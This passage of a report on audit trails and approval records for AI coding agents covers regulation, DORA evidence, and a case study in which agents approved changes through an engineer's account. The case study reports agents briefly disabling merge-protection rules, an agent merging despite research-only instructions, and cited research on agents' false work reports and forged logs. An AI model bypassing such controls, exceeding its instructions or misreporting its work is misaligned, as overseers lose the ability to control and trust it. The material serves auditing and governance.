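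The rule requires the trail to record times "independently", so that an operator can't fill them in later. The word doesn't mean that a second person has to approve anything. Quality departments at drug companies usually sign off on software changes, but § 11.10 doesn't require them to.

The trail also covers records, not source code. If an agent edits the program that stores batch records, § 11.10(e) doesn't by itself require a trail of the edit. However, § 11.10(a) requires the company to validate its systems for accuracy, reliability and the ability to detect altered records, so the company would need evidence that the program still meets these requirements after the edit. If the agent instead corrected a batch record directly, the trail should capture the correction.

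In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, written for a pharmaceutical engineering society, Gabriel Buta says that many teams reduce the rule to logging who changed what and when, and that inspectors quickly find the gaps.

Part 11 requires companies to have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, and § 11.100 requires each signature to be unique to one individual. A company could let an agent prepare a change and its documents, but it could not give the agent its own signature or let it use an employee's.

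### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, though companies sometimes assume they cover every AI agent. Article 12 requires that these systems can record events automatically, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee them effectively. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that provide and use the systems must keep the logs, generally for at least six months, and users must assign oversight to competent people.

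A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product.

Writing software is on neither list, so an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk class, even when the software it writes is high-risk. For example, Annex III covers an AI system that sets health insurance prices, but not the agent that writes its code, because the agent does not set prices. The system's provider must still meet the Act's requirements for that system, including after an agent changes its code.

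A system's risk classification depends more on its intended use than on the underlying technology. If the claims company used the same model to score its engineers' performance from their session logs, that system could be high-risk, because Annex III covers the evaluation of workers.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component to components whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or assisting users don't qualify. A coding agent used by a lift manufacturer therefore doesn't become a safety component just because the company's products are regulated.

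The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. As of December 2026, the logging and oversight articles therefore do not apply even to high-risk systems.

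Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If coding agents substantially redesign an old insurance-pricing system in 2028, it could come under the Act without anyone at the company having decided that it should.

### Whether approvals make software safer

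Many engineers regard change approval as paperwork that slows releases without preventing failures, and decent evidence supports them. The DORA research programme (DevOps Research and Assessment, unrelated to the EU regulation) surveys software teams about their practices and results. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that approval by an external body, such as a manager or a change advisory board, was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The programme's 2019 report found that teams with such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and again found no sign that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes.

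These are correlations from surveys that predate coding agents, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to create approval boards, which could hide any benefit from the boards. The result is still plausible, because a board that meets once a week knows less about the code than the team does, and teams that have to wait for it may combine their work into larger, riskier releases.

The finding concerns approval from outside the team. Teams that used peer review did better, and the researchers recommended it as a way to separate duties. The finding is therefore evidence against the change advisory board, but not against a colleague's approval in a pull request. It is in tension with the EU DORA regulation, because the stricter reading of Article 17 pushes firms toward the kind of external approval that performed worst.

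Defenders of approval can reply that it serves accountability as well as safety. Suppose the January change to payout rounding had also sent the leftover fractions of a cent to an engineer's account. The code would have passed its tests, caused no outage and given nobody a reason to revert it, so it would count as a successful change in the DORA programme's data. Failure rates can't measure how well approvals deter this kind of fraud, or whether a company can later establish who authorised a change.

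Many companies do more in the name of this reply than it justifies. It supports having someone other than the requester authorise changes that could move money or alter accounts, and keeping proof of that approval, but not weekly meetings, long forms or a manager's signature on a spelling correction. The claims company could have an independent approver for the payout code and a standing rule for its help pages. The merge gate could enforce both and save the evidence as each change merges.

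## What the record of each change must show

A merge gate can save accurate evidence about every change without showing an auditor whether a person approved it. Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers, found that it had this problem while preparing for a SOC 2 audit. *Who Approved This?*, by its technical lead, Adam Manji, analyses all 786 pull requests the company merged in its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026.

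### Approvals at Bashi AI

Agents were involved in 657 of the 786 changes (84%), as far as Manji could tell. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. He inferred agent involvement in the other 428 because they came from his own account, where his agents opened nearly all the pull requests. Session transcripts, which survived for part of the period, confirmed the inference for 330 of the 342 changes he could check.

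No agent had its own account. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they opened, approved and merged changes while logged in to GitHub as him. The company's two other engineers also used agents, which worked through the engineers' accounts. When an engineer opened a pull request, one of Manji's sessions reviewed it, checked that the tests had passed and submitted an approval as Manji.

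From 3 October, the company fully enforced a rule that every merge into its main branch, the shared codebase, needed a passing test and an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges up to 16 October, excluding automatic dependency updates, met the rule. But for 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

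For some of those 71 changes, Manji made the decision and an agent passed it on. For others, he left the decision to the agent. He kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell them apart. An auditor who drew 25 of the 263 merges at random would get about seven of the 71 on average, and nothing on GitHub would distinguish them from the rest.

The engineers' accounts approved the other 192 merges, but Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One engineer told him that agents read the code, run the tests and draft the review, while the engineer checks their findings and decides what to post. A person made the decision in these cases, but relied on the agents' reports and could easily miss a fault that the agents had missed.

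The study covers one company with three engineers, and the period of full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, manages the engineers who answered his questions, and used Claude to help analyse the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% therefore can't be generalised to other companies. But one case is enough to show that a fully enforced gate can pass changes even when nobody can identify who really approved them. The findings are also easier to believe because they reflect badly on a company that wants a clean audit.

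### Checking the gate from the records

Most companies rely on the platform to enforce their merge rule. Manji instead recalculated whether each merge had met the rule, using the times and commit hashes that GitHub keeps. This can find merges that went through while enforcement was off. For each pull request, the check has five steps:

1. Find the commit hash of the pull request's last revision before the merge.
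2. List the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer later replaced with another review.
3. Require at least one of these approvals to name that exact revision.
4. List every run of the required test on that revision that started before the merge, and take the latest.
5. Require that run to have passed, and to have finished before the merge.

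The check has to retrieve every run because GitHub returns only the latest by default, and a rerun after the merge could hide an earlier failure. Checking all 786 pull requests takes roughly a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, few enough for a company to run the check on a schedule.

Two merges from 14 October show how the check works. Agents had redesigned part of the product's interface in a stack of eight pull requests, each built on the one below. An engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. An agent then merged each of the upper seven into the one below it, and later merged the bottom one into main.

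| | Pull request 1337 | Pull request 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Main | The branch of the pull request below it |
| Approval | 17:51:59, on the merged revision | Between 17:05 and 17:15, on an earlier revision |
| Test on the merged revision | Started 18:06:05, passed 18:06:30 | Started 17:27:29 |
| Merge | 18:06:44 | 17:16:56 |
| Result of the check | Pass | Fail |

Pull request 1344 fails on both counts. Nine seconds before it was merged, the agent merged the pull request above into it, creating a new revision that nobody had approved. The test on that revision started more than ten minutes after the merge, so although it passed, its result can't have been a reason to allow the merge.

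The engineer's first approval of pull request 1337 became outdated in the same way. But GitHub's protection covered the main branch, so GitHub dismissed that approval and blocked the merge until the engineer approved the new revision.

The check has gaps even when it works as intended. It doesn't require a pull request to include the latest version of main, though a merge queue can fix that. It also looks for a test by name, and on 7 October Bashi AI reorganised what ran under that name, so an auditor would need to know what the test contained on the day of the merge.

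### What the check found

Until 27 September, Bashi AI's administrators could merge without an approval, and only 103 of 391 merges passed the check. The failures were mainly due to missing or outdated approvals, since the required test had passed before 379 of the merges. The team began working under the rule on 28 September, but 18 of the next 59 merges still failed the check. Fourteen of these were approved only after the merge, and four were never approved.

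Of the 18, 17 went into main or production, and each of these coincided with an agent switching off part of the rule. On 29 September a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, during security repairs the company had logged as an emergency, a script suspended the rule for administrators before each merge and restored it immediately afterwards. Anyone who checked the settings between merges would have found the rule in force.

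Suspending a rule in an emergency can be legitimate. Manji expects an auditor to treat a late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval. But the auditor can do this only if the company records each suspension and the reason for it. The problem of users bypassing change controls is older than agents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, warns that source code tools may allow it. At Bashi AI, agents made the bypass quick and routine because the login that let a session approve a change also let it suspend the rule.

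On 1 October the company's merge script recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required test, and the change log repeated the mistake. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day, so the changes themselves may have been fine. But an auditor who relied on the change log would have accepted four false results. The script now reads the result of the named test on the exact revision.

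The agent that collapsed the stack on 14 October merged seven pull requests in 58 seconds. Six of them failed the check, but merging them broke no rule because the company's control covered only the main and production branches. The combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, passed the gate before it entered main. Still, GitHub's history shows the technical lead merging six pull requests on outdated approvals, which a later reader could easily mistake for deliberate overrides. The record of each change should therefore include the branch it was merged into.

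Two days later, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", that a wrong but valid-looking figure be fixed. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as full approvals. Both changes then merged through Manji's account without the fix. The check can't catch this either, because it reads only a review's status, not its text.

The company Mirage avoids this problem with its AI reviewer. According to Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included*, its system treats "Conditionally Approve", or anything else short of a clear approval, as a request for changes. Human reviewers should likewise request changes first and approve once the author has met the condition.

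### Who acted and who decided

A merge record names the account that merged the change, but someone else may have decided to merge it. Chung and Hassan (2026) found this problem when classifying 29,585 agent pull requests from public projects in *Collaborator or Assistant?*. Automation accounts performed 54 of the merges. In 33 of these, a person had reviewed the change first, so the automation only carried out that person's decision.

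The other 21 had no recorded review. The logs don't show whether someone set them to merge automatically once their tests passed, someone waived the usual rule, or no one made any decision about them.

Chung and Hassan conclude that people still hold almost all the authority to merge. Their data may not be able to show this, because they identified agents by the type and name of the account, so an agent that merges through a person's account counts as a person. At Bashi AI, 317 of the 332 merges from 28 September went through Manji's account, and agents carried out or triggered at least 310 of them. Their method would probably have classified all 317 as human. Nobody knows how many public projects work this way, but the true number of merges by agents could be far higher than 54.

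An approval has the same ambiguity. It shows only that an account performed the action the platform stores as an approval, so it reveals little about what the approver did. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined 121 documents on four coding agents, including product manuals, descriptions of GitHub's controls and providers' legal terms. Several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the agent's output, but the documents describe no record that would show that anyone had done so.

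Farrag and Saber also found that products credit work in opposite ways. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code can reply to reviewers through the user's own account, with only a label in the text to show that an agent wrote the reply. A company that uses both products therefore can't rely on account names to tell people's work from agents' work. Farrag and Saber studied documentation rather than practice, so the products may keep undocumented records.

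GitHub's audit log has useful fields for agents that have their own identity. According to *Audit log events for agents*, an event can show that an agent acted, which session it acted in and which person initiated it. That is more than Bashi AI had, but the person who starts an agent's work isn't necessarily the one who decides to accept it. These fields would probably not have helped with Manji's sessions, because the sessions used his login and GitHub would have recorded only Manji.

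Companies also need to choose carefully which GitHub records they keep. Farrag and Saber point out that the audit log shows that someone submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or just a comment. The pull request's review data includes the type of review and the revision that the reviewer approved.

### What each record needs

A record should start with who asked for the change and why. The requester's identity determines who can independently approve the work. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person who directs an agent as the author of the change, however much of the code the agent wrote. The project it describes follows NQA-1, a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. If an engineer has one agent write a change and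 another approve it, the engineer is both originator and verifier. An auditor can see this only if the record names the person who directed each agent.

The record must also identify the exact model, the version of the agent program, the instructions the agent worked from and the session. Without these details, nobody can check whether a track record applies to the agent that made the change. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar record that begins with the agent's version, model and permissions, and also includes a delegation chain showing on whose authority the agent is acting.

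Agents' own accounts of their work need checking. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a system in which separate programs capture the agent's commands and file changes, and another program compares these with the agent's report. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* found that AI-written summaries of session logs sometimes shortened or obscured the agent's decisions, so a company should keep the log as well as the summary.

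*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) argues that an agent's claim to have completed a task should never be enough to prove that it did. The record should therefore take test results directly from the CI system and include each test's name and version, the revision it ran on, and its start and finish times.

A single commit hash may not be enough to identify the code. Many teams "squash" a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one with a new hash. The record needs both the hash the reviewer approved and the hash that went live. Code also often changes after review. At Bashi AI, new commits caused GitHub to dismiss at least one approval on a quarter of the pull requests merged after 28 September (84 of 332). Dismissed approvals remain visible in the history, so a company that counts approvals from an export has to leave them out.

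The record must include the name of the person who approved the change, their authority at the time and what their approval meant. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant they had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, not that they had read every line. That may be a reasonable standard, but an auditor can't assess it unless the company has written it down.

Records of AI reviews also need precise terms. Every Copilot review on GitHub now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment doesn't count toward the merge rule, but an actual approval by Copilot does if administrators allow it. A record that only notes "Copilot: ready to approve" therefore leaves it unclear whether the AI's opinion helped the change merge.

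If a change received less review than usual, its record must show its risk tier, why it was assigned that tier and which rule allowed it to merge. Recording the tier also fits ordinary IT governance practice. COBIT, a framework many companies use, requires changes to be "logged, prioritized, categorized, assessed, authorized", according to GitHub's *Demonstrating end-to-end traceability with pull requests* (2023).

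It helps if a fixed rule makes the final decision on the tier. North explains that at Rewind, AI reviewers report findings, but ordinary code turns them into a risk grade and decides whether the AI's approval is enough. An auditor can read that code and the policy file behind it, and rerun the decision on the same findings.

The record should also preserve the track-record evidence that the company relied on when it allowed the reduced review. If the company looks up the agent's current track record instead, it could justify a decision made in March with evidence from November. *Correct Is Not Governed* adds that records should show which decisions depend on a fact, so that people can find those decisions if the fact turns out to be wrong. For example, if the claims company discovered that the people who read its sample of help-page corrections had missed a type of fault, it could find every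 correction that was merged based on that sample.

Finally, the record has to list any exception, such as a suspended rule or a late approval, along with who or what made it, when, and why. If there were no exceptions, the record should include an explicit "none" and a reference to the history of the gate's settings, because an empty field could also mean that nobody checked.

Sourcegraph's *Compliance-first AI* argues that the record should also list the files the agent read before making the change. Sourcegraph sells a tool that produces such a list, and it acknowledges that nobody expects one from a human engineer. After a mistake like the claims panel's missing fifth state, a company could use the list to search for every change by an agent that had read the outdated documentation. The list is less important for a spelling correction.

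### A change merged without human review

Suppose an agent at the claims company corrects the opening hours on a help page, and the company's policy lets such corrections merge without a person's review. A complete record could look like this, with invented names and details and all times in UTC:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Ticket WEB-312, "Phone line now closes at 18:00", from Ruth Palmer, content manager, 17 November 2026, 09:14 |
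| Agent | Own account "help-pages-agent", session 7f3a, agent program 4.2, model "example-model-2026-09-01", instructions at revision 51d0c3e |
| Change | Pull request 4821 into main, one line in help/contact.html |
| Revision | 9c41e7a (last revision of the pull request), b70d2f4 (resulting commit on main) |
| Risk tier | Low, assigned to 9c41e7a at 09:27:05 by path rule version 12, because every changed file is in the help directory |
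| Tests | "Site checks" version 8, from CI: on 9c41e7a, started 09:27:10, passed 09:29:42; on the combined code in the merge queue, started 09:33:15, passed 09:35:50 |
| Human review | None |
| Rule that allowed this | Change policy version 6, section 3: this agent's text corrections to help pages may merge once they have a low tier and passing tests |
| Decision and authority | David Lang, head of engineering and owner of the change policy, adopted section 3 on 1 October 2026; it expires on 31 December |
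| Track record relied on | 160 text corrections by this agent configuration in September, all read by a person, with no harmful faults (95% upper bound 1.9%; policy limit 4%); October's random sample of 150, also with none |
| Merge | Merge queue, 09:36:02, at the agent's request |
| Exceptions | None; no change to main's protection settings since 1 October (settings log, entry 88) |
| Added on 1 December | Not drawn in November's random sample; no revert or incident |

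Lang made the decision behind this correction when he adopted the rule, almost seven weeks before the agent acted. The record doesn't suggest that he or anyone else read the correction, so it is better evidence than any of Bashi AI's 71 approvals, which look like a person's review but may not be. An auditor can check whether Lang had the authority to adopt the rule, whether the evidence supported it and whether it covered this change.

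Most of this information already exists when a change merges, so software can collect it without anyone filling in a form. The rule, the decision and the track record are the same for every correction under section 3, so each record can link to a saved version of them.

Manji's check would fail this merge, because nobody approved it. For changes like this, the company could replace the approval steps with four others:

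1. The rule was in force at the time of the merge.
2. Every changed file was within the rule's scope.
3. The exact revision had a low-risk label before the merge.
4. The agent's configuration matched the one in the track record.

The steps for tests would stay the same. If someone upgraded the model on 10 November without updating the rule, the fourth step would catch every later correction, even though the files and tests looked normal.

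Some companies already keep records with many of these fields. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that more than 19% of the software company's pull requests are approved without a human reviewer. Intercom labels each of these pull requests and records the review comments, the approval decision, the test results and the merge. It consulted its auditors before expanding the system. Mirage also agreed its policy with auditors, and a person there looks at every AI-approved merge within the week.

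These descriptions come from the companies themselves and don't include an auditor's opinion on how the controls worked over a full period. They are good evidence that such records are practical, but weaker evidence that auditors will accept them.

Intercom says auditors should see the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved a change. That is sensible for the tests, the revision and the merge. But the record must also show clearly which of the two approved the change, as Intercom's labels do. Otherwise, the company ends up in the same position as Bashi AI.

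### Separate identities and protected settings

A record can accurately show who acted only if each agent has its own identity. At Rewind, the AI reviewer posts under a bot account, so nobody can mistake its approval for an engineer's. Rewind also requires a person to press the merge button on any change that an agent wrote, and North says this person becomes accountable for releasing it. This rule works only if agents cannot use engineers' logins. It would have achieved little at Bashi AI, where agents merged changes through Manji's account.

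Giving agents separate accounts doesn't stop them from approving changes. As *Who Approved This?* explains, the permission that lets an account open pull requests on GitHub also lets it submit reviews, so an agent's approval could satisfy a rule that requires only one approval. Anthropic recommends requiring approval from a code owner, giving every path an owner and making sure that all the owners are people. Agents can then still comment and submit reviews, but their approvals don't satisfy the rule. Anthropic also advises companies to dismiss approvals when new commits arrive, prevent anyone from bypassing the rule and keep the owners' credentials away from agents.

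If every path has a human owner, every change needs a person's approval to merge, even the correction to the opening hours. A company that wants a tier without review has to leave that tier's paths without an owner and have the merge gate enforce the tier's conditions there. The list of owners then needs a human owner, like any other file that defines the merge rules.

Anthropic says that with its recommended settings in place, the pull request is the audit record. The pull request does record most of what happened to the change, including the review findings, the fixes and the approval. But it doesn't normally include the gate's past settings, the agent's track record or the reason the company trusted the agent with this kind of change, so the company has to add these.

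Keeping people's credentials away from agents is probably the hardest of these measures, because an agent on an engineer's laptop can often use whatever the engineer is logged in to. Telling the agent not to use those logins isn't enough. On 19 August one of Bashi AI's agents merged two pull requests although its instructions were to do research and take no action. The company found out through a routine query, not from the agent's report. By early October Manji had written 45 standing corrections for his agents, and 35 of them were text with no technical control to enforce them. It is safer to run agents where they have only their own logins, and to make each approval require a step that agents can't perform, such as touching a physical security key.

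Agents also should not be able to change the settings that control them. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms in the documents they examined that can hold an agent's work until a check takes place. According to the vendors' documentation, customers can switch off, leave off or bypass 13 of them. Where a repository's rules block GitHub's own agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that may bypass the rule. This exempts the account that the rule most needs to cover. Only a few named people should be able to edit these settings, and the company should log every edit with its time, author and reason.

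Three days after the study ended, Bashi AI had not adopted most of these remedies. Agents still worked through Manji's account, and the branches used for stacks were still unprotected. Manji plans to give agents their own identities before the auditor tests the company's controls, and to disclose the approvals they submitted as him. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, and he expects the auditor to draw the sample from changes in production. The proposed remedies follow from what went wrong, but the company can't yet show that they work.

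Even with separate identities, some entries in a record may be untrustworthy. If an agent can fill in the field that names who made a decision, "approved by David Lang" is only the agent's claim. The entry has to come from an action Lang took through an account no agent can use, such as approving version 6 of the change policy.

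## Protecting the record from loss and alteration

A record counts as evidence only if software captures events as they happen and stores them where the agent can't edit them. The report an agent writes when it finishes a task doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a field the agent can fill in. The record also has to last for as long as an auditor may ask for it.

### Agents' reports of their own work

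Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the session logs. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went further than the log supported. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably below 37%.

They also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated the task's success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code skipped every database instruction because each one began with a comment, and the user found out only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

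Yang and colleagues built a detector that catches many unfaithful claims in a report by checking each claim against the session log. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, about 13 points more than a model simply asked to find such claims. But the detector depends on the log, which the agent program usually writes too.

### A hash chain with three entries

The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash, and with a secure hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find other data that gives the same hash.

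Suppose someone at the claims company merges a change to the payout code although its tests failed. The log could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, tests failed on revision 5ac81f0 | None | 3f9a |
| 2 | 14:10, engineer approved revision 5ac81f0 | 3f9a | b71c |
| 3 | 14:12, revision 5ac81f0 merged | b71c | 08de |

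Later, someone edits entry 1 so that the tests appear to have passed. The hash of entry 1 becomes e40b, which doesn't match the 3f9a stored in entry 2. If they replace 3f9a with e40b, the hash of entry 2 changes too and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later entry. Git protects code the same way, since each commit hash depends on the hashes of the commits before it.

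However, a person who controls the whole log can use a computer to rewrite all the later entries quickly, even in a long log, which leaves a valid chain with a false first entry. Changing the last entry is even easier, because no later entry contains its hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries, and a plain hash chain revealed them at every position except the last.

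Signing each entry makes the record harder to rewrite without detection. A program computes a signature from the data and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a separate service holds the secret key and signs each entry, an agent can't replace old entries with new ones that pass the check. But the company that runs the service still can, and so can anyone who steals the key.

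Keeping a copy of the latest hash outside the company also protects the record against changes by the company itself. If the claims company had sent 08de to its auditor that night, a rewritten chain would end in a different hash, and the auditor would notice. That hash protects all the entries before it, but not those added later, so a company that sends one every night leaves up to a day's entries open to rewriting.

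Some systems publish these hashes on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 log entries on a cheap network if the company publishes one hash for every 100 entries, or about $6,900 on Ethereum's main network. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on anyone to trust. A company and its auditor can agree on a commercial timestamping service, or the auditor can keep the hashes, so they have little need for one.

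### False and missing entries

A valid hash chain doesn't guarantee that the log entries are true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider, then made the agent program write false logs in 28 runs. The program left out the model's reply in half the runs and invented a sentence in the rest, and the chain was valid in all 28.

Logs can also be wrong by accident. When a model sent the agent program SWE-agent several commands at once, the program refused them, asked for a single command, and left both the model's message and the refusal out of the saved log. Refused messages left gaps in the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. Dai and colleagues also found that none of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a log an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

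Reading the log carefully is not enough to find such problems. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 logs, the best of three AI models detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine logs. Human volunteers, by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Checking the agent program's log against a second log worked far better. Dai and colleagues used an outside log, which the agent program could not edit, to record all traffic between the program and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Ordinary software then compared the two logs. It treated anything only in the outside log as an omission, and anything only in the agent program's log as an invention or an edit. The software found 64 of 66 planted alterations. In 84 unaltered logs, it reported only real gaps that SWE-agent had left.

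Recording both the model's messages and the machine's activity was important. In another experiment, the agent program changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the false result also entered the record of messages. But the operating system had recorded that the test process ended with an error, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

These runs lasted at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that the outside log's operator is honest. The model provider's records can help check the operator. For the 84 runs, the provider's copies of all 708 model calls matched the outside log exactly.

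For most changes, a company doesn't need to build a system like this. GitHub, the CI system and the release system already record the approval, the tests and the release independently of the agent, as long as no agent can administer them. The outside log is more useful for commands that leave no trace in the change, such as reading customer data or deleting a database. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. This would cover actions on outside services that support the scheme.

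Auditors may already compare a company's list of changes with its release log to check that none are missing. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the same principle to claims about agents. One unapproved change disproves the claim that a person approved every change to the payout code. Proving the claim requires a complete release log that the agents can't edit, however many approved changes the auditor finds. If part of that log is missing and no unapproved change has been found, the claim remains undecided. Zhao would have the auditor report the missing part separately as a problem.

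### Standards for the evidence

Several standards cover parts of this evidence, but none covers all of it. Git has long supported signed commits. in-toto defines a format for attestations, which are signed statements that a named party performed a named step on a named revision. SLSA's *Source* sets requirements for how a code platform controls and records changes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardizes the names of the details that software logs about an agent's work. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) records which lines of code came from AI. Many projects also add a label to the commit message.

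| Standard | What it can show | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commits | Someone with a particular key signed this exact revision | Whether a person or an agent used the key, and whether anyone reviewed the code | Established |
| in-toto attestations | A particular signer made a claim about this revision, such as that its tests passed | Whether the claim is true | Established, but formats for agents are still drafts |
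| SLSA source requirements | Which rules the platform enforced when the revision entered a branch | How carefully anyone read the code | Version 1.2 |
| OpenTelemetry conventions | Which models and tools the agent program reported using, and when | Whether the log is complete or someone has altered it | In development |
| Agent Trace | Which lines an AI reportedly wrote, with which model and in which conversation | Who approved the change, and whether the record is genuine | Draft 0.1.0 |
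| Commit labels | The author or a tool disclosed AI help | Whether the label is accurate, and whether unlabelled changes used AI | Varies between projects |

A commit signature identifies the signer only as reliably as the company controls access to the signing key, because an agent that can use an engineer's key can sign as that engineer. Signatures also don't carry over when a platform squashes commits.

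SLSA comes closest to what an auditor needs. Its Level 2 requires the platform to create evidence about each revision when the change is made. Level 3 also requires continuous enforcement of the company's own rules, and after a lapse, the claim of continuous enforcement must start from a new revision. An agent at Bashi AI suspended the approval rule for ten seconds to merge one change, which would have required the company to restart its claim.

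Level 4 requires two "trusted persons", whom SLSA defines as humans, to agree to each change. A company can grant a permanent exception to a "trusted robot", but only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code alone. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories or update dependencies. A coding agent that takes instructions from any engineer may not qualify, so a company that lets agents merge without review should probably aim for Level 3. SLSA also lets each platform choose the format of its detailed evidence, so an auditor can't expect the same files from every company.

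The in-toto format works well for storing agent records, but developers haven't agreed on what those records should contain. Patchwork has its own format for linking an agent's session to a commit, and leaves the feature off by default while that format stabilises. *Predicate Specification* (2026) is a competing draft that records the model, the agent's instructions and whether a person approved the result. A company can start signing its test results and approvals in the in-toto format now, but the fields about agents will probably change.

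OpenTelemetry's conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release by 21 August. The conventions include separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that answered, which is useful because a general model name can point to different versions over time. But companies mostly use this kind of logging to find faults and often keep only a sample. A sample is enough for measuring speed, but an audit trail needs an entry for every change.

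Agent Trace provides detail that Git lacks, and Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) reports early interest from teams that want it. The format has no field for a signature, and the hash in its examples, murmur3, is designed for speed rather than security. The format also does not specify where to store the records or what to do when developers rewrite a branch's history. Each record can link to the conversation that produced the code, but the link is useless once that conversation is gone.

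Commit labels are the weakest evidence, because any program that can write a commit message can add or omit one, but they are still useful for disclosure. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* describes the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" label, which names the agent and the model version. The kernel project forbids agents from adding "Signed-off-by", the label contributors use to certify their right to submit the code. This keeps a tool's involvement separate from a person's legal statement.

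Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, had reached its final-draft stage in September 2026. An internet draft on agents' identities would require tamper-evident logs, but its minimum fields omit details such as the recipient of an email, so a company that recorded only those fields could show that an agent sent something but not to whom.

### Transcripts and models that disappear

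According to *Who Approved This?*, Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days. If an auditor drew 25 changes evenly from the past year, the transcripts for about 23 would be gone. Bashi AI's GitHub plan also didn't let it retrieve the audit log through the API. To establish when its merge rules had changed, the company had to rely on the surviving transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write and that contained four false test results.

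Before the audit period begins, a company should check what its tools keep and for how long. A separate program, not the agent, should copy each transcript to the company's own archive when the session ends. The archive should block edits and early deletion, and keep records long enough to cover the audit and any legal duty to retain them.

Saving the transcript doesn't make it possible to repeat the work. Even if the provider still offers the model, the model can give a different answer to the same request. Some providers accept a seed, a number that controls the model's random choices, but OpenTelemetry's documentation describes repeated requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result.

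An auditor rarely needs to reproduce an output by running the model again and getting the same code. The auditor usually needs to reconstruct a decision, which means showing from saved records what the decision-maker saw, which rule applied, who had authority and what they decided. Rerunning an AI reviewer in December doesn't show that its January review took place, even if the answer is the same, and a different answer doesn't show that the January approval was wrong.

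The company can still repeat the steps that follow fixed rules. It can run the January version of the path rule on the January list of changed files and should get the same risk tier. It can often rerun the tests too, if it has kept their code and the software they depend on. A test that depends on the date may give a different result, however. For steps that involve a model's judgment, the company has to keep the model's input and output, because these may be the only evidence of how the decision came about.

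The model's private reasoning is less important. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out of their logs because it varies between models and because providers may prohibit keeping it. They record the action the model proposed and what actually ran.

### Secrets and personal data

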